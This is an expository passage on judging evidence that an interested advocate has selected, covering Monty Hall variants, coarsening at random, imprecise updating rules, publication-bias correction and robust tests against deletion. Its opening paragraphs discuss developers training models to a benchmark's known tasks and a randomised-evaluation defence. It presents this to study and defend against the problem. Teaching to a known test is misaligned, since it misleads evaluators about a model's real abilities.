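Random choice can also help when the advocate prepares for a test instead of selecting from evidence he already has. AI developers prepare in this way for benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that evaluators use to score AI models. A developer who knows the tasks can train a model to do well on them and neglect other abilities that matter. The score is then accurate for those tasks but misleading about the model as a whole.

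In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can reliably prevent this if the evaluator lacks some of the tasks that matter. They propose that the evaluator announce a random procedure, wait until the developer has chosen a model, and then draw the tasks. In the simplest version, the evaluator draws a single task, and the developer does best by training for every task that might come up, in proportion to how likely each one seems. These can include tasks the evaluator doesn't have, as long as the developer thinks the evaluator might have them.

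Let μ be the importance of each task to society and π the developer's belief about how likely the evaluator is to draw it, both written as probabilities. Truong and colleagues prove that the model's average performance, weighted by importance, falls short of the best possible by at most

4B × TV(μ, π)

B is the largest difference in score that any task allows. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and π assign to any group of tasks. If the developer's beliefs match the importance of the tasks, the shortfall is zero. If scores run from 0 to 1, the shortfall can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing once the distance reaches 0.25. A developer who correctly guesses which tasks the evaluator lacks can still neglect them.

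The protection also weakens each time the evaluator reuses the procedure, because each round reveals some of the tasks. Even if the developer's beliefs initially match the importance of the tasks, the bound on the shortfall after m revealed tasks is 4Bm/(m + F), where F is the total number of tasks that matter. With 400 tasks, the bound guarantees nothing once the evaluator has revealed about 133 of them. Using fewer tasks per round slows this loss but makes the scores noisier.

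Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep finding and filling gaps in the pool, for example through audits and user reports. They tested this in a simulation with 400 tasks based on real benchmark data, in which the evaluator initially knew about only four of the eight skills that mattered. The shortfall kept growing over 200 rounds without corrections, but with regular corrections it rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating the pool slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default.

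The developers in the simulation were simple learning rules, and a real developer's beliefs about a hidden test are hard to measure. Adding tasks is also slow. HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to audit, so they have to trust that the evaluator drew the tasks as promised.

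## When the selection rule is unknown

A judge often has to interpret evidence from an advocate whose selection rule she doesn't know, with no chance to set terms in advance. She can consider every rule he might have used and work out the range of beliefs those rules would justify, or she can estimate his rule from patterns in the evidence.

### Monty Hall with an unknown host

Take the Monty Hall game again, with a host who always has to open another door and avoid the money. The contestant picks door 1 and he opens door 3. He had no choice if the money is behind door 2, but if it is behind door 1, he chose door 3 with some probability q that the contestant doesn't know. Bayes' rule gives

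P(money behind door 1 | host opens door 3) = q / (1 + q)

If the host opens door 3 only when he has to, q is 0 and door 1 certainly loses. If he tosses a coin, door 1 wins with probability 1/3. If he opens door 3 whenever he can, door 1 wins with probability 1/2.

The contestant's lower probability for door 1 is therefore 0 and her upper probability is 1/2. These are the smallest and largest probabilities compatible with what she knows about the host's rule. In *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, De Cooman and Zaffalon also interpret them as limits on betting. The contestant will buy a bet on door 1 at prices below its lower probability, sell one at prices above its upper probability, and do neither at prices in between.

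The contestant can still decide what to do even though her belief is undetermined. Door 2 wins with probability 1/(1 + q), which is never less than 1/2, so switching is never worse than staying. De Cooman and Zaffalon conclude that she has no strict preference and would need some payment, however tiny, to switch, because the two doors are equally good if q is 1. But this considers only the door that the host actually opened. No host can favour both doors at once, and a contestant who always switches wins two thirds of the time whatever q is.

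This depends on the host having to open a door. If he is allowed to leave both closed, he might open one only when the contestant has picked the door with the money. The lower and upper probabilities that the money is behind door 1 are then 0 and 1, and switching may be a mistake.

Even in the standard game, the contestant ends up less certain than she started. Before the host acts, the probability of door 1 is exactly 1/3. Afterwards it can be anything from 0 to 1/2, whichever door he opens, and she knows this in advance. Conservation of expected evidence still holds for each possible host. If q is 0, for example, door 1 has probability 0 after the host opens door 3 and 1/2 after he opens door 2, which he does twice as often. The ranges omit this connection between the two outcomes. Shafer (2022), in *Comment*, discusses Gong and Meng's work showing that updating itself becomes problematic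 when probabilities are imprecise.

### When the judge can ignore selection

Statisticians have a name for the condition under which a judge can safely take a message at face value: coarsening at random. "Coarsening" means that the judge learns only that the truth is somewhere in a set of possibilities. The condition is that the probability of each message m is the same in every state of the world where m is true. For any two such states x and y,

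P(m | x) = P(m | y)

*Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which the condition fails. Someone rolls a fair die and reports either "it is 1, 2, 3 or 4" or "it is 3, 4, 5 or 6". If you hear the first report and take it at face value, the probability of a 3 is 1/4. But if the roller tosses a coin to decide what to say after a 3 or a 4, half of the 3s lead to the other report, and the correct probability is 1/6.

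No rule for choosing between these reports satisfies the condition for both. The roller always gives the first report after a 1 or a 2, so the condition for that report would require him always to give it after a 3 or a 4 as well. By the same argument, the condition for the second report would require him never to give the first one after a 3 or a 4.

Grünwald and Halpern prove in *Updating Probabilities* that coarsening at random holds for every selection rule only if no two possible messages can be true together. If there are two overlapping messages and the source sometimes uses each, the condition can hold only when the probability that both are true is 0 or 1. An advocate usually has several true things he could say, so his possible messages overlap.

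Shafer argued in 1985 that correct updating requires knowledge of the protocol, the rule that determines what information arrives in each case. According to de Cooman and Zaffalon, he also observed that "we do not always have protocols in practical problems". Few people took up his argument for many years, and de Cooman and Zaffalon suggest that textbooks are partly to blame, because the standard definition of conditional probability makes the protocol look irrelevant.

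The condition is more plausible when someone other than the advocate chooses the question. Grünwald and Halpern describe a process that always satisfies it, in which a sensor is picked by some method unrelated to the truth and whatever it shows is reported. The condition also holds when a judge draws a question at random and always gets a true answer. It is no longer guaranteed if the advocate can decline to answer, because "no answer" is compatible with every state of the world. Patients who drop out of a drug trial create the same difficulty. The researchers can ignore the dropouts if the drug affected them in the same way as everyone else, but in one study physicians thought its effect on them was very different.

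### Two conservative rules

De Cooman and Zaffalon propose a way to update without assuming anything about why information is missing. In their example, 1% of patients have a disease, the test for it is always right, and one patient's result is missing. If results go missing by chance, the probability that the patient is ill stays at 1%. But it rises to 100% if the clinic loses only positive results, and falls to 0% if it loses only negative ones. A doctor who knows nothing about how results go missing can say only that the probability is between 0% and 100%.

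Their conservative updating rule applies the same reasoning to any set of missing facts. The judge lists every way of filling in the gaps, calculates the probability of the hypothesis for each, and reports the lowest and highest. If e stands for the facts she has and r for a possible set of values for the missing ones, then

lower probability of H = minimum over r of P(H | e, r)
upper probability of H = maximum over r of P(H | e, r)

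Filling in every possible value for every missing fact treats every gap as suspicious, even when the judge knows that some are innocent. Zaffalon and Miranda (2014), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, therefore divide the missing facts into two groups. Under their rule, the judge fills in every possible value only for facts whose selection she doesn't understand. She handles facts that went missing at random as usual, often by leaving them out of the calculation.

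The urns from earlier sections illustrate both rules. Suppose someone draws three balls from an urn that is equally likely to be red or yellow. One ball rolls under a cupboard before anyone sees its letter. An advocate, who doesn't know the urn's colour, gets the other two and can show both, one or neither. He shows the judge an A, which favours red by 4.5 to 1, and keeps his other ball hidden.

| How the judge treats the two missing balls | Lowest probability of red | Highest probability of red |
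|---|---|---|
| Both missing at random | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Conservative updating rule: fills in both | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Conservative inference rule: fills in only the hidden ball | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Under the conservative updating rule, the worst case for red is that both missing balls are Ds, and the best is that both are As. Under the conservative inference rule, the judge ignores the ball under the cupboard, because its letter didn't affect whether it was lost. A hidden D would exactly cancel the A, making the probability of red 0.50, while a hidden A would make the odds 20.25 to 1 in favor of red.

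Both rules assume that the advocate's choice depends on the truth only through the facts on the judge's list. If he knew the colour of the urn and showed an A only when it was red, the A would prove that the urn was red, and the correct probability would be 1, which is outside both ranges. In *Updating with incomplete observations*, De Cooman and Zaffalon recommend treating "missing" as one of the values a fact can take when a gap is a clue to the truth. This is sound advice, but the judge can follow it only if she knows how likely the gap is under each hypothesis, and she has no way to find that out about an unknown advocate.

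### Are the ranges too wide to use?

The obvious objection is that a judge who reports "between 0.18 and 0.99" has said very little. De Cooman and Zaffalon themselves give an example using an artificial medical network. A patient smokes and has an abnormal X-ray, but the doctor doesn't know whether the patient has tuberculosis, bronchitis or shortness of breath. Ordinary updating puts the probability of lung cancer at about 0.65. The conservative rule gives a range of 0.10 to 0.94, so the doctor has to suspend judgement.

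The problem gets worse as more items go missing. In the urn example, each additional hidden ball multiplies the highest odds by 4.5 and divides the lowest by 4.5. With three hidden balls, the probability ranges from 0.05 to 0.998. If the judge has no idea how many balls the advocate is hiding, the range is 0 to 1, and she needs a limit on how many he could have hidden.

A wide range can still be useful if it leads the judge to look for the right fact. In another example based on the same network, Zaffalon and Miranda imagine a patient who is short of breath. A junior doctor has established that the patient either smokes or has recently visited Asia, but not both, and hasn't found out which.

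| What the doctor assumes | Probability of cancer | Probability of tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| The patient visited Asia | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| The patient smokes | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| The gap is random | 0.42 | 0.05 |

A doctor who assumes the gap is random suspects cancer and thinks it would hardly matter whether the patient has visited Asia, so she sees little reason to ask. If she orders an X-ray and it is abnormal, the probability she assigns to cancer rises to 0.86. A conservative doctor asks because she sees that the diagnosis depends on the missing answer. In the example, the patient had visited Asia, so after the same abnormal X-ray the probability of tuberculosis is 0.75 and that of cancer is only 0.15.

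Partial knowledge of the rule also narrows the range. Suppose the judge in the urn example learns that the advocate would never hide a ball that favours red. The hidden ball must then be a C or a D, and the range shrinks from 0.50–0.95 to 0.50–0.78. If she also learns that he hides every C and D, she knows the whole rule, and the probability of red is 0.66.

But a narrower range can be wrong if the judge is mistaken about which gaps are harmless, or is unlucky. Zaffalon and Miranda use six complete patient records to estimate the chance of tuberculosis after a visit to Asia at 0.375. They then delete two travel histories and one diagnosis, and treat only the missing travel histories as possibly selective. The range becomes 0.50 to 0.87, which excludes the original estimate. The deleted diagnosis was negative, and the calculation fills it in from the remaining records, where tuberculosis is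 more common among travellers.

Van Ommen and colleagues instead look for a single probability that is safe to use whatever the selection rule is. They model the problem as a game in which a quizmaster chooses messages to make the judge's predictions as bad as possible, and the judge chooses predictions to keep her worst-case penalty as low as possible. In the Monty Hall game, this gives a probability of 1/3 to the contestant's original door and 2/3 to the other closed door. A contestant who reports 1/3 for the original door has an average squared error of 0.22 whatever q is, compared with 0.25 for one who reports 1/2. In the die game, if the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the true outcome, a judge who hears "1, 2, 3 or 4" should give 1 and 2 a probability of 1/3 each, and 3 and 4 a probability of 1/6 each.

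In these solutions, the judge gives an outcome the same probability after every message compatible with it, a property van Ommen and colleagues call reverse coarsening at random. For example, she gives a 3 probability 1/6 after either report. In many games, this property identifies the best answer under a wide variety of penalties, but in others the best answer depends on the penalty.

The judge gets a usable number, but the number doesn't show how little she knows. It protects her against an opponent who wants to keep her uninformed, but van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge that such opponents are rare. A company that wants to look good isn't trying to make her predictions as bad as possible. If she knows what it wants her to believe, she can usually use that to predict better.

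### Estimating the rule from its traces

A judge who sees many selected results may be able to estimate the selection rule, but not from the messages alone. Grünwald and Halpern describe a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that, with finitely many possible messages, any mixture of them could have come from a process that satisfies coarsening at random. The judge therefore needs either a second look at the same facts or an assumption about what unselected evidence would look like.

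Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, develop a method of each kind. They assume that the published studies in a field come from a larger set, and that a study's chance of publication depends on its result. Researchers and journals both contribute to this selection, and the methods do not separate their effects. They often favour statistically significant results, which would be unlikely if there were no real effect. By the usual standard, a result is significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary by chance.

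The first method uses replications, in which researchers repeat a published study on new people from the same population. If nobody had selected the originals, the original and the replication would be interchangeable. A significant original with an insignificant replication would be just as common as the reverse. Let p(a) be the probability of publishing a study with result a. Then

(frequency of original b, replication a) / (frequency of original a, replication b) = p(b) / p(a)

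Suppose that 1,000 original studies are each paired with a replication, and exactly one result in each pair is significant. The original will be the significant one in about 500 pairs. If journals publish every significant original and a tenth of the others, the judge will see about 500 pairs with a significant original and 50 with a significant replication, and can infer that significant originals are ten times as likely to be published. She can't tell whether the publication rates are 100% and 10% or 50% and 5%, so she still doesn't know how many studies are missing.

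Andrews and Kasy applied this method to large replication projects in experimental economics and psychology. They estimated that significant results were 10 to 50 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. The method requires researchers to report replications regardless of the result. It would fail if journals published only replications that debunked the original.

The second method compares precise studies with imprecise ones and needs no replications. Without selection, the estimates from imprecise studies should look like those from precise studies with extra noise added. Suppose the true effect is always 1, and journals publish every significant result and a tenth of the others. Studies with a standard error of 0.25 are nearly always significant, so the published ones average about 1.0. Studies with a standard error of 1 are significant about 17% of the time, and the published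 ones average about 1.9. The judge can use this gap to estimate the publication rule.

This method assumes that a study's precision is unrelated to the true size of the effect. If researchers run small studies only where they expect large effects, the same gap will appear without any selection. The method also assumes that publication depends only on the ratio of the estimate to its standard error. When Andrews and Kasy applied it to economics and psychology, using only the original studies, it gave similar results to the replication method. They also applied it to a collection of minimum wage studies. Studies that found a significant negative effect on employment were about four times as likely to be in the collection as those that found a significant positive effect.

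Once the judge has estimated the selection rule, she can correct for it. Suppose one research team after another tests the same treatment until a journal publishes a result, and the journal publishes every significant result and a tenth of the others. The treatment either does nothing or has an effect large enough to give a significant result 80% of the time. The published estimate is twice its standard error, just enough to be significant. At face value, this favours a real effect by about 5.4 to 1. But a team testing a useless treatment would get published only 14.5% of the time, compared with 82% for an effective one, so there are probably more unpublished attempts behind the result if the treatment is useless. After correction, the odds are about even. If the estimate were three times its standard error, the corrected odds would still favour a real effect by about 16 to 1.

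The correction depends on the hidden attempts. If the judge knows that only one team ran the study, she can use the published result without correction, because the journal's decision depended only on that result.

### When unanimous evidence lowers confidence

Perfect agreement can also be a sign of selection. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues show in *Too good to be true* (2016) that more supporting evidence can reduce confidence in a hypothesis once the judge allows for a systemic failure, a fault that affects all the observations together. They apply the argument to archaeological finds, legal evidence and the testing of prime numbers for cryptography.

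Suppose that witnesses look at a police line-up one at a time. Each has an 80% chance of picking the suspect if he is guilty and a 20% chance if he is innocent. There is also a 1% chance that the police have arranged the line-up so that every witness will pick him regardless. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and all n witnesses pick the suspect, then

odds of guilt = (0.99 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.01)

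| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.53 |

The first few witnesses to pick the suspect are persuasive because a fair line-up could easily produce that much agreement. But even if the suspect is guilty, twenty fallible witnesses in a fair line-up will all pick him only about 1% of the time. If all twenty do pick him, there is a 64% chance that the police rigged the line-up, in which case the witnesses have provided no evidence about whether he is guilty.

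An advocate who shows only favourable items has the same effect as a rigged line-up. If a judge isn't sure whether she has the full record or a selection, a long run of favourable results should make her suspect a selection. How long the run must be depends on how reliable each item normally is. If witnesses were right 99.9% of the time, twenty of them agreeing would be unremarkable.

### Why an advocate can hide the traces

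An advocate who knows how the judge looks for selection can avoid the patterns that reveal it. Unanimity is the easiest to avoid. If sixteen of twenty witnesses pick the suspect and four don't, the judge knows that the line-up wasn't rigged in the way she feared, and the odds of guilt are over 16 million to one. An advocate with many witnesses to choose from therefore benefits from calling a few who disagree, just as someone might, on a larger scale, trim a dataset until it looks complete.

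The comparison of precise and imprecise studies is harder to defeat, because the advocate would have to choose studies so that estimates at every level of precision seemed to centre on the same false value. Suppose the true effect is 0 and he wants it to look like 1. With a standard error of 1, about one study in six gives an estimate above 1, so he has plenty to choose from. With a standard error of 0.25, only about one in 30,000 does. He can leave out the precise studies, but the judge may notice that they are missing.

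Replications are even harder for the adversary to manipulate if other people run them and report every result. But he can still distort this evidence if he can influence which studies they repeat or which replications get published.

The advocate can also change his rule after the judge has learned it. Zaffalon and Miranda describe records with two yes-or-no answers, where a claim is true if exactly one answer is "yes". At first, the second answer is missing only when the first is "yes" and the second is "no". The judge learns that "yes, missing" means the claim is true, and this holds in all the past records she set aside for testing. Then the rule changes so that the second answer is missing only when both are "yes", and the judge is wrong every time she sees that pattern.

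No test on past records could have warned the judge that the selection rule would change. Zaffalon and Miranda argue that people often withhold information deliberately when they communicate, so a judge has little reason to expect the selection rule to stay the same. Under the conservative updating rule, whenever she saw "yes, missing", she would have concluded only that the probability of the claim was between 0 and 1. She would have learned nothing from the pattern while the old selection rule lasted, but the change would not have misled her.

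## Tests that tolerate a limited amount of deletion

A judge who estimates an advocate's selection rule can go wrong when the rule changes, but he may learn nothing if he allows for every possible rule. As a compromise, robust statistics assumes that an adversary can interfere with at most a certain share of the data, without assuming anything about how he picks it.

### Three kinds of contamination

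Statisticians have studied such adversaries since the 1960s, and they call the interference contamination. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, distinguish adversaries who can add false observations, remove real ones, or do both. Let p(x) be the probability of observation x in the original data and p′(x) its probability in the data the judge sees. The three standard models are:

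| Model | What the adversary can do | Limit on what the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, or Huber, contamination | Mix in a share ε of forged observations | p′(x) ≥ (1 − ε) p(x) |
| Subtractive contamination | Remove a share ε of the real observations | p′(x) ≤ p(x) / (1 − ε) |
| Total-variation contamination | Remove some observations and forge others | p′ and p differ by at most ε in total variation |

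An advocate who can withhold evidence but not forge it is a subtractive adversary. His deletion budget ε is the largest share of the original observations that the judge thinks the advocate could have removed.

Deletion is less dangerous than forgery for some purposes. A single forged measurement can move an average by any amount, but Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, points out that the ordinary average of well-behaved data tolerates a little deletion. For example, removing the lowest tenth of normally distributed measurements raises their average by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

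Suppose an advocate shows the judge 60 successes and 40 failures, and she is sure that he removed at most a tenth of the original data. There were then at most 111 observations, so he removed at most 11. If these were all failures, the original success rate was 60/111, or about 54%. If they were all successes, it was 71/111, or about 64%. In general, if a share s of the visible observations are successes, the original rate lay between

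(1 − ε)s and (1 − ε)s + ε

If 60 of the 100 observations an advocate presents are successes, and the judge knows that he deleted less than one sixth of the original observations, she can conclude that more than half of the originals were successes. She doesn't need to know why he deleted any. But if he picked the 100 from 1,000, the original success rate could have been anything from 6% to 96%.

The range has width ε however much data the judge sees. With 6,000 successes and 4,000 failures, chance variation would matter less, but a budget of a tenth would still leave a range of ten percentage points. Other kinds of contamination usually limit accuracy in a similar way. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (De Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) describes how the best possible error falls as the sample grows, then levels off at a value that depends on the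 contaminated share.

### Capping what one observation can contribute

A judge who only has to choose between two hypotheses may be able to do so even when the evidence leaves a wide range of possible values, because the whole range may support the same hypothesis. The usual method, the likelihood ratio test, multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations and compares the product with a threshold. A few observations with extreme ratios can decide the result, so an adversary can greatly distort it by changing how often such observations appear.

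In 1965, Peter Huber proposed a clipped likelihood ratio test, which caps the contribution of each observation. He worked out the best caps for additive and total-variation contamination. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) gives explicit formulas for deletion.

The red and yellow urns show how the test works. As before, the red urn holds 45% As, 25% Bs, 20% Cs and 10% Ds, and the yellow urn the reverse. With a deletion budget of 10%, the judge proceeds as follows:

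1. She finds the deletions that would make the two urns look most alike. From every 100 red balls, the adversary would remove 10 of the 45 As. From every 100 yellow balls, he would remove 10 of the 45 Ds. The two distributions that remain are called the least favourable pair.
2. She calculates the likelihood ratio of each kind of ball from this pair. As now make up 35 of 90 red balls and 10 of 90 yellow ones, so an A favours red by 3.5 to 1 instead of 4.5 to 1. A D favours yellow by 3.5 to 1. Bs and Cs keep their original ratios of 1.25 and 0.8.
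3. She multiplies these ratios for all the balls she sees and compares the product with her threshold.

If p and q are the probabilities under the two hypotheses, the upper cap c is the solution to

Σₓ max(p(x) − c × q(x), 0) = ε

For the urns, this gives 0.45 − 0.10c = 0.10, so c = 3.5. Swapping p and q gives the reciprocal of the lower cap. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that no deletions within the budget make this test err more often than those in the least favourable pair. The judge can therefore treat the problem as an ordinary choice between the two distributions in that pair.

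| Deletion budget | Cap on an A | Balls the judge must see for the same accuracy, compared with no deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 times as many |
| 20% | 2.5 | 3 times as many |
| 30% | 1.5 | 12 times as many |
| 40% | 1 | No number is enough |

An adversary who can delete 40% of the balls can reduce 100 balls from either urn to the same 60: 10 As, 20 Bs, 20 Cs and 10 Ds. The test stops working at 40% because that is the total variation distance between the urns.

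Just below that limit, the caps can reverse the verdict. Suppose an advocate draws 1,000 balls from the yellow urn, in exactly the expected proportions, and removes 360 of the 450 Ds. The judge sees 100 As, 200 Bs, 250 Cs and 90 Ds. Without caps, these balls favour red by about 49 to 1. With caps for a budget of 36%, each A or B counts as 1.13 and each C or D counts as 0.88. There are 300 As and Bs and 340 Cs and Ds, so the test correctly favours yellow. The advocate gains nothing by removing Ds instead of Cs, because the caps make them count equally.

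These caps protect the judge against deletion in either direction. She can tolerate much more deletion if she knows that the advocate wants her to believe "red" and would never hide an A. Even if he removes half of a yellow pool, only about 20% of the balls he shows will be As, compared with at least 45% if the urn is red. She can tell the two cases apart until the budget reaches about 78%, the share he removed in the earlier example when he cut 1,000 yellow balls to 222. The formulas in Vallinayagam and colleagues' paper also allow a different budget under each hypothesis.

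### Small errors in the budget

The judge can rarely be sure of the budget, so the test's sensitivity to it matters. Vallinayagam and colleagues find that this sensitivity can be extreme.

Suppose each observation is heads, tails or a rare third outcome. Under the first hypothesis, 50.08% of observations are heads, 49.90% are tails and 0.02% are the rare outcome. Under the second, heads and tails are equally common and the rare outcome never occurs. This is a numerical version of the example that Vallinayagam and colleagues use in their proofs.

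If the adversary can remove at most 1.8 observations in 10,000, some of the rare ones must remain. The judge needs to see about 150,000 observations to have a 95% chance of finding one if the first hypothesis is true. Raising the limit by a ninth, to 2 in 10,000, lets the adversary delete every rare observation, so the judge has to rely on the tiny difference between heads and tails. She then needs about 4.2 million observations, 28 times as many, for similar accuracy.

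A judge who sets the budget slightly too low can become confident in the wrong hypothesis. Suppose she assumes a budget of 1.8 in 10,000, but the adversary can remove 2 in 10,000 and deletes every rare observation. She treats their absence as evidence for the second hypothesis because she expects a few to have survived, and this outweighs the small excess of heads. If the first hypothesis is true, her test will typically favour the second by around 100 million to one after a million observations, and these odds will grow with more data.

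If the judge knows only that the budget lies in some range, she should use the top of the range. Her test will then be valid for every smaller budget too, although she may need far more data than if she knew the true budget. Some problems are less sensitive to the budget. In the urn problem, for example, raising it from 10% to 11% makes little difference.

### Deletion compared with forgery

Forgery is sometimes much harder to withstand than deletion at the same ε, but Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that a modest change in ε makes up for the difference. If a judge has enough data to withstand a deletion budget slightly above 5%, then some fixed multiple of that amount is enough to withstand 5% forgery. If the adversary can do both, she needs at most the same multiple of the data required for a deletion budget slightly above 10%. The multiple doesn't depend on which hypotheses she is comparing,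 but the result requires ε to be small and at most a quarter of the total variation distance between them.

So knowing that every item is real reduces the amount of data the judge needs by less than one might expect, because an adversary can often make two hypotheses look alike just by deleting the items that distinguish them.

The basic models also assume that the adversary fixes his strategy before seeing the particular observations, whereas an advocate normally looks through his evidence first. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that seeing the observations first helps the adversary no more than a slightly larger budget would, again up to a constant factor in the amount of data.

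### Evidence that deletion can't erase

Deletion cannot create observations, so an observation that is impossible under one hypothesis rules that hypothesis out no matter how much has been deleted. Suppose a faulty machine writes a particular error code in 5% of its log entries, a working machine never writes it, and the manufacturer can delete 2% of the log. A single surviving code proves that the machine is faulty, so the test does not cap the code's evidential weight.

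The manufacturer also can't hide all the codes. If the machine is faulty, at least 3 of every 98 remaining entries contain one, so a judge would see 100 entries without the code less than 5% of the time. If the code appeared in only 1% of entries, though, the manufacturer could delete them all, and the judge would learn nothing from their absence. Vallinayagam and colleagues' general condition is that observations impossible under the other hypothesis must together make up a larger share of the data than the deletion budget.

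If the manufacturer could forge entries, the judge would also have to cap the weight given to the code, because someone could have planted it in the log of a working machine.

### How few observations would reverse the conclusion?

The judge can also start from the conclusion and ask how much deletion would overturn it. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) look for the smallest group of observations whose removal would reverse a study's result.

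Trying every group is impractical because there are over a billion ways to drop four observations from 400. Broderick and colleagues instead calculate how much the result would change if each observation counted slightly less. They rank the observations by this effect and add up the largest effects until the total is big enough to reverse the result. Then they rerun the analysis without those observations to check.

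They applied the method to a study of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Oregon had used a lottery to decide who could enrol, and researchers surveyed people's health a year later. The study found benefits on every measure, most highly statistically significant. But for most measures, removing about 0.5% of the roughly 22,000 people was enough to turn the estimated benefit into a harm. For one measure, the number of days on which poor health did not interfere with usual activities, removing ten people made the significant result insignificant.

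Other results were much more robust. In a study of cash transfers to poor households in Mexico, reversing the estimated benefit in the final period required removing 6.6% of the observations.

A larger sample doesn't necessarily protect a result against deletion. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, removing the highest 1% lowers their average by about 0.027 standard deviations, whatever the sample size. With a million observations, an effect of 0.02 standard deviations is 20 standard errors from zero, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Yet an adversary could reverse its sign by removing 1% of the data. Whether a result survives deletion depends on the size of the effect relative to the variation between observations, which the standard error doesn't show on its own.

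This check is most useful to someone who has the full dataset and wants to know how easily an advocate could distort it. It can mislead a judge who sees only the advocate's selection. If the advocate shows 100 successes and no failures, no further deletion can make failures the majority, but he may already have hidden 200 of them. The judge also needs to ask how many observations the advocate would have had to hide for successes not to be the majority in the full dataset. If he shows 60 successes and 40 failures, he would have had to hide at least 20 failures to produce a tie, or 21, about 17% of an original 121 observations, to conceal a majority of failures.

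### When the advocate hides most of the evidence

Cherry-picking from a large pool usually means deleting nearly everything. An advocate who shows three balls out of fifty has removed 94% of them, which is more than the urn tests can tolerate even if the judge knows which side he favors. A judge can use these methods only if she has independent reason, such as numbered records, to believe little is missing. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) notes that if observations can go missing for any reason, it is in general impossible to converge on the truth, even with unlimited data.

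Reliable inference is sometimes possible even when a lot of data is missing. In *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random*, Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2024) study cases where every kind of observation keeps some minimum chance of being seen. Their example is an income survey in which people with very low or very high incomes were less likely to respond, but the response rate was between 60% and 85% at every income level. They find that selectively hiding observations does much less damage in such cases than forging them. This is compatible with the near-equivalence described above, because an adversary with a deletion budget can remove every observation of a rare kind.

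Suppose the observations follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, and the judge knows how many are missing. The adversary can hide up to half of the observations at any value. If two possible averages are half a standard deviation apart, any value more than about 1.4 standard deviations from their midpoint is more than twice as common under one average as under the other. The adversary can't hide enough observations at these values to cancel the difference, so the judge can use them to tell the two averages apart.

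With enough data, she can therefore estimate the average as precisely as she likes, but the amount she needs rises very quickly with the precision she wants. If the two averages are only 0.1 standard deviations apart, she has to look about 7 standard deviations from the midpoint, where fewer than one observation in 100 billion falls. The method also relies heavily on the distribution being exactly normal that far out.

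List-decodable estimation is another approach to mostly untrustworthy data. If only 20% of the data is a fair sample and an adversary has forged the rest, he could create four false clusters that look just like the real one, and no method could reliably tell which is real. The judge can still produce a short list of estimates, at least one of which is close to the truth. If she can verify a few observations independently, she may be able to rule out the others.

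Let α be the share of data that is a fair sample. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) describes an early efficient method that produces a list of around 1/α estimates, the best of which has an error of roughly 1/√α. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that, for normally distributed data, a longer list can include an estimate within any chosen distance of the truth. When that distance is halved, the proven upper limit on the list's length rises to about the fourth power of its previous value.

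List-decodable methods don't help against pure cherry-picking, because they need some share of the visible data to be a fair sample. If an advocate shows only his best three balls out of fifty, no part of what he shows is a fair sample.

It can help if every observation keeps some minimum chance of being seen, because part of the visible data then behaves like a fair sample. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026) use this in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* to estimate the average of normally distributed data with many dimensions, even when selective hiding may affect most of the observations. They produce a list of rough estimates, compare them to pick one nearly as good as the best, and then refine it. Because the adversary can only hide real observations, with enough data only one answer fits the pattern of those that remain. If the adversary could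 forge data, several estimates could fit equally well however much data the judge had.

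## Hearing two opposed advocates

When an advocate hides most of his evidence, the judge needs outside information about what he left out. An opponent who has seen the same evidence can supply that information, and has a reason to, because he benefits from revealing anything the advocate benefits from hiding. The judge may then not have to work out what is missing.

### How an opponent can replace sophistication

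Suppose a court has to set damages, the full evidence supports $40,000, and the judge takes whatever she sees at face value. If the evidence presented points to $60,000, the defendant can bring the figure down to $40,000 by showing everything the plaintiff left out. If it points to $20,000, the plaintiff can raise the figure in the same way. The judge can only end up at $40,000, without having to think about anyone's motives.

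In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examine when competition between advocates brings out the truth. A sophisticated judge who knows what evidence exists and what the advocate wants may not need competition, because unravelling already forces a single advocate to disclose. If the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, adding advocates is not generally enough, but competition can make up for her lack of sophistication or information if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed. In other settings, she needs both competing advocates and a sceptical reading of what they show.

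Competition between advocates fails most obviously when both want to hide the same fact. Two divorcing spouses may disagree about how to divide their money, but both may want to hide an undeclared bank account from the court. If they do, a naive judge will never hear about it, however fiercely they fight over the rest.

Each side must also be able to disclose without the other's consent. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, describes work by Onuchic and Ramos on two colleagues whose evidence reveals both their contributions at once. Each wants the judge to think highly of his own contribution. If either can disclose alone, the judge always learns both contributions. If both have to agree, and each contribution is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, they disclose only when both contributions are above 0.38, which happens 38% of the time.

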